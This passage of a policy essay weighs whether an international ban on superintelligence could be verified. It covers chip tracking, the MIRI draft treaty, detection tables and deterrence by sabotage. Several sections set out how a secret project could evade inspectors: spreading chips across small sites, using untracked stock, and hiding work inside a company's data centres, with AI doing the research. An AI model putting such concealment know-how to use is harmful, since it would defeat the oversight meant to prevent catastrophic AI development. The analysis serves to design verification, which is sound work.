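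A rough sum shows how these disagreements interact. Let q be the chance that superintelligence ends in catastrophe if companies develop it under supervision. Let w be the chance that somebody builds it in spite of a ban, and d the chance that their version ends in catastrophe. Leaving aside unlicensed projects under supervision, the ban is safer if

w × d < q

Suppose that an outlaw project that succeeded in building superintelligence would have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. If supervision reduces the risk only to 10%, a ban is safer as long as it keeps the chance of anyone succeeding below 20%. If nobody knows a safe method and the risk under supervision is also 50%, almost any ban that stops some of the work is an improvement. But if Amodei is right and supervision can reduce the risk to 1%, a ban is safer only if it keeps the chance of anyone succeeding below 2%.

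## Whether a forbidden AI project could be hidden

The chance that someone builds superintelligence despite a ban depends on what a secret project would need and how much of that outsiders could see. An AI project relies on a material that is easier to control than uranium, but it needs far fewer people than the atomic bomb did, and its results are much easier to copy.

### What a secret project would need

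Very few companies can make the specialised chips that train advanced AI. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could build a secret factory for such chips today. The consultants of 1946 hoped that uranium would give them a similar bottleneck, but many countries have uranium in the ground.

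Chips are harder to control once somebody has bought them. The world already has about 20 million advanced AI chips, and most of them do ordinary commercial work. They leave no radioactive traces for an inspector to swab. A bomb uses up its uranium, but a chip used to train a forbidden system can be running a commercial chatbot again the next day.

The largest AI projects use data centres that are too big to hide. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, put the biggest one operating in September 2026, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, roughly a hundredth of that size. But as at Hanford, the size of a site is much easier to see than its purpose. A satellite picture does not show whether a data centre is training a forbidden system or running a permitted one.

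An AI project needs far fewer people than the Manhattan Project, which employed about 120,000. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff between them. It quotes the head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. A small group can keep a secret more easily, but a rival's intelligence service can also watch most of the people who might join it.

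Stolen knowledge is more useful in AI than it was in nuclear weapons. Soviet spies got the design of the plutonium bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and make the plutonium. Someone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, has the model itself and needs only enough chips to run it. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* compares the problem with Los Alamos and argues that protecting weights from foreign governments would take unprecedented security.

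### The MIRI draft agreement

In November 2025, Scher and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the full text of a possible treaty. The United States and China would lead it, and it would limit each training run by the number of computing operations:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is banned.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run, and it may use only methods on an approved list.
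- Below 10²², anyone may train a model without permission.

The limit is far below the frontier. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much computing power. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training makes a system dangerous, and improvements in algorithms keep increasing what the same computing power can achieve. People could keep using existing models but could not retrain them with more than 10²³ operations.

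Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep the chips in a declared facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of measurement, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would register these clusters, update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. As with the uranium mines of the 1946 plan, an undeclared cluster would be a violation whatever its use.

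The draft would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, that allows training outside monitored sites, or that produces better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it is necessary here because a limit on computing power gets weaker as algorithms improve.

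Enforcement would begin with sanctions and could end with cyberattacks or air strikes on data centres, including those of countries that never signed. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its chip clusters.

The draft's inspection rules have a serious weakness. Any member could ask for a surprise inspection, but an executive council would have to approve it unanimously, and the council would at first consist of the United States and China. Each could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, which members of the Chemical Weapons Convention cannot do. Yet the draft lets a single country attack a site on credible evidence and has the council review the attack afterwards. China could veto an inspection of a Chinese data centre but not an American air strike on it, and the United States would be in the same position. A blocked inspection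 would be a strong warning sign, but the draft leaves few peaceful ways to respond to one.

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept all this at once, so they sketch six stages:

1. The United States and China make a joint declaration and begin tracking chips.
2. They open secure channels and tell each other about large training runs in advance.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking them.
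4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers work on making superintelligence safe.
6. The world builds it, using what they have learned.

The hotline that the two countries agreed to set up in September 2026 would fit the second stage.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft treaty could fail if a member government secretly backed its own superintelligence project, and they say it is hard to predict how well their measures would prevent this. If leaders came to suspect such a project, they would have to weigh the risk that it succeeded against the risk of abandoning the treaty and racing to build superintelligence themselves. The American government was in a similar position in 1942, when it was racing a German atomic project that hardly existed.

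### Finding undeclared computers

Inspectors have to find a hidden cluster before it finishes a forbidden training run. Scher and colleagues estimate how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the 10²⁴ limit, and set a target for finding each:

| Cluster size (in H100s) | Time to reach the limit | Target for finding it | Satellites and aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Very useful |
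| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Somewhat useful |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Little use |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Little use |

For clusters of 1,000 chips or fewer, the targets leave almost no time to spare. They also assume the government concerned is helping with the search. But the limit is deliberately low, so exceeding it once would probably not produce anything catastrophic.

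Chip sales records are the best place to start looking for a hidden AI project. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of hoping to spot secret data centres, because so few companies make the chips. Using public information, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the roughly 20 million chips to the companies that own them, but it has located the buildings that house only 15% of the total. It was looking only for large sites, and a government with sales ledgers and police powers could do much better.

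Inspectors could also look for the other equipment a data centre needs. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest using the records of companies that supply specialised components, along with infrared images and news reports. Large sites need substations and transmission lines, which even commercial satellites can photograph. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats such images as an independent check on building permits and company announcements. A heavy user of electricity, such as an aluminium smelter, could be used to hide a data centre, so Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors visit those sites too.

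To find small clusters, inspectors would depend mostly on whistleblowers. The draft offers them and their families asylum, and Scher and colleagues expect that many people would be willing to report a project they thought might kill everyone. But the Soviet biological weapons programme had a huge staff and still stayed largely hidden until a defector described it.

### Checking declared sites

Checking a declared data centre is easier, because inspectors know where it is and can stay there. They could install cameras, measure the electricity the chips use and rerun a sample of the work to see whether the owner described it truthfully. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors also check the building's design for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do.

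One promising method would limit the connections between chips. Training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished one does. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links within each group but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry a model's answers to its users but not the data needed to train across many groups.

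*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) also proposes putting a device on every wire carrying data into or out of a data centre. The device would record a short code computed from the data, and altered data would produce a different code. An auditor could later demand the original data and check it against the recorded code, making it very hard for the owner to smuggle out the results of undeclared work through those wires.

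Most of these tools are not ready. Scher and colleagues think chips that could report reliably on themselves, even if a government tampered with them, are two to five years away. Until then, inspectors would have to stay on site or make sure the chips were switched off. Switching them off is crude but reliable, and it is the main reason Koopmanschap and Barten think the problem of declared sites can be solved. They reviewed eight proposals for AI agreements and found that most of the attention goes to declared sites and much less to finding hidden ones. They expect finding hidden sites to become impossible first.

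### Verifying a ban on research

A ban on research is harder to check than a limit on chips. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 measures that might help and sorts them by target:

| Target | Number of measures | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers |
| Declared organisations that might break the rules | 12 | AI systems that review the organisation's code |
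| Declared chips | 5 | Reviewing training runs for new methods |
| The spread of dangerous models and knowledge | 3 | Preventing AI that can do AI research |

Scher's rankings are informal judgements of costs and benefits. He considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the best ways to find secret projects. He cites an American programme that gives people who report securities fraud 10–30% of the resulting penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For declared organisations, he prefers automated checks, which can search a company's code or its AI systems' work without showing everything to a foreign inspector.

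Inspectors could expose a secret project indirectly by checking training runs for new methods. A group that discovers a better algorithm on a few hidden chips will want to use it on a large cluster, and most large clusters are declared. An inspector who finds an unfamiliar method there has evidence that somebody did the research. This would not catch a group that had enough hidden chips to use the algorithm at scale.

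The research itself may need very little equipment. Scher cites a study of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that developers could have produced about half of those methods with fewer than eight H100s. The MIRI draft does not require anyone to register a cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret group would struggle to tell which of its discoveries would work at a larger scale.

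Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut total effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level, though he calls the figure speculative. If he is right, the residual share, r, is at most 0.1, so the ban would backfire only if secret research were more than 10 times as dangerous.

### Chips that nobody has tracked

When a ban began, millions of chips would already be in private hands. Epoch names no specific owner for about 4.5 million of the chips it counts, including 1.1 million that it attributes only to China. Many of the rest belong to small companies that a government could identify, but Koopmanschap and Barten think that hundreds of thousands or even millions have no known owner. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A million chips would fill a hundred sites of the smallest size that satellites can reliably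 find.

If inspectors control new production, nobody can add to a hidden stock of AI chips, and the stock should shrink because chips typically last only a few years. It could still become more capable, since algorithms may improve faster than the chips wear out. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If a quarter of the hidden chips failed annually, the rest could still do about 2.25 times as much each year as the year before (0.75 × 3).

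### Better algorithms

The same threefold annual improvement in algorithms reduces the number of chips a hidden project needs. The following table shows how many H100s it would take to match Grok 4's training within 90 days, based on the MIRI estimates of chip speed and the assumption that algorithms keep improving as fast as they would without a ban.

| Years after mid-2025 | H100s needed | Chance of finding the site |
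|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64,000 | High, by satellite |
| 2 | 7,000 | Satellites might miss it |
| 4 | 800 | Uncertain |
| 6 | 90 | Low |
| 8 | 10 | Very low, and nobody has to register it |

The starting point could be too low, because Grok 4 is not a superintelligence and a dangerous system may need much more computing. The rate of progress is also uncertain. AI now speeds up AI research, and if progress were twice as fast as the 2024 estimate, the eight years would become four. A single discovery can also suddenly reduce the computing needed. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven.

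Advocates of the MIRI draft answer that this is why it bans the research too. If the ban slowed progress to a tenth of its usual pace, the eight years would become eighty. Even a much less effective ban would add considerable time. But how long inspectors can keep finding hidden projects then depends on the research ban, the part of the agreement they are least able to check.

### Work spread over many sites

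A group could divide its chips among many buildings, each too small to attract attention, and link them over the internet. Twenty sites with 500 chips each would hold 10,000 chips in total, as many as a single data centre at the limit of what satellites can detect. Scher and Thiergart regard this as a serious problem for any scheme that exempts small data centres.

Dividing the work between sites wastes computing time, however, because the connections between buildings are slow. Each additional site also brings more purchases, electricity bills and people that inspectors could notice. If each of the twenty sites had a 5% chance of being discovered in a year, and the chances were independent, inspectors would have about a 64% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). The MIRI draft also counts linked chips as a single cluster and bans research on training divided between sites.

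Better algorithms also weaken this protection. After two years of improvement at the usual pace, the same work would need only about two sites, and the chance of finding one of them would be about 10%. Better methods of training over slow links would weaken it further, but there is no comparably good estimate of how fast these methods are improving.

### Secret work inside a lawful organisation

An AI company might be able to hide forbidden work in the data centres it already has. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a forum post that describes itself as speculative, suggests how a company could conceal a breakthrough. AI systems would do most of the research under a few trusted managers. Unlike human researchers, these systems could not go home and talk about the work, and the company could monitor everything they wrote and erase their memories. The company would keep selling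 weaker models, so its data centres would look the same from outside. The post calls such concealment somewhat unlikely, because the company would still need investors and vast amounts of electricity, and its employees might leak.

That scenario is mostly about what companies could do legally today, when few outsiders can look inside. Under the MIRI draft, such a company would have inspectors in its data centres, and could also have auditors in its offices and software checking its code. Hiding the work would be much harder than it is now.

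A government would find it easier to hide a project. The draft allows lighter checks at sensitive sites, such as the data centres of armies and intelligence agencies, because no country would agree to open them fully. Those are the most likely places for a secret state project. Extra automated checks might partly make up for the lack of visiting inspectors, if the other side trusted the equipment.

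Automation will make it harder to catch either kind of organisation. Scher says an illegal project currently needs both experts and computers, but will need only the computers once AI can do the research. The project would then have fewer people to recruit, and investigators would have fewer people to watch or persuade to talk. Scher expects a substantial shift within several years, and METR's finding that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress suggests this shift has begun.

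### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists would rely on threats instead of inspections. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argues that a government would sabotage a rival's AI project if it saw that the rival was close to dominating the world through AI. The government might start by quietly spoiling training runs, then launch cyberattacks on power supplies and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. The paper calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". If every government expects to be sabotaged, none gains much by rushing ahead.

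Sabotage needs no treaty, so it can be used against a country that would never sign one. But it depends on detecting the rival's project at least as much as a ban does. Under the MIRI draft, a large undeclared cluster is suspicious in itself. Without a ban, large AI data centres are legal and common, so spies have to work out which one is about to produce something decisive. They could easily miss a breakthrough in algorithms, or mistake an ordinary project for a dangerous one and prompt an attack on it.

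The threat also gives governments a reason to bury their data centres or spread them out, much as Iraq hid its nuclear work after the bombing of Osirak. Sabotage may only delay a determined country. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly made by the United States and Israel, which destroyed many of Iran's enrichment centrifuges in 2010. By 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60%.

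### Who could hide a project

Individuals and small groups can hide research now, but not a frontier training run. Training a model to match Grok 4 in 90 days would take 64,000 chips, which would cost about $2 billion at 2025 prices. At the usual rate of progress, the same task would take 800 chips four years later and cost about $25 million, which a rich criminal group could afford. After eight years, a small business could afford it.

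Established AI companies would find it hard to hide a project under a ban. Their chips are on record, rivals know who their best researchers are, and some of their employees have publicly supported a ban. Hiding a project could become easier if AI systems replaced most of the companies' employees.

Most governments would also find it hard to run a secret AI project at present, because they would have to import the chips and the countries that make them could refuse to sell. But chip smuggling into China shows that export controls can be evaded. A government that already had several thousand untracked chips might be able to run a serious secret project within a few years if algorithms kept improving.

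The United States and China could already plausibly hide a project. Both have the chips, the researchers and military sites that foreigners cannot enter, and either could mislead inspectors about what it owned. A site the size of Colossus 2 would still reveal the project, but one with a few thousand chips might not. Each country's intelligence services would also be looking for the other's project, far more closely than the West looked for Soviet biological weapons in the 1970s.

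The best opportunity to hide a project would come before a ban took effect, while nobody was required to count chips. Scher and colleagues doubt that any large secret state data centre exists yet, but warn that governments may build them as they realise how superintelligence would affect their power. They recommend that governments start tracking chips now, whether or not they ever agree on a treaty.
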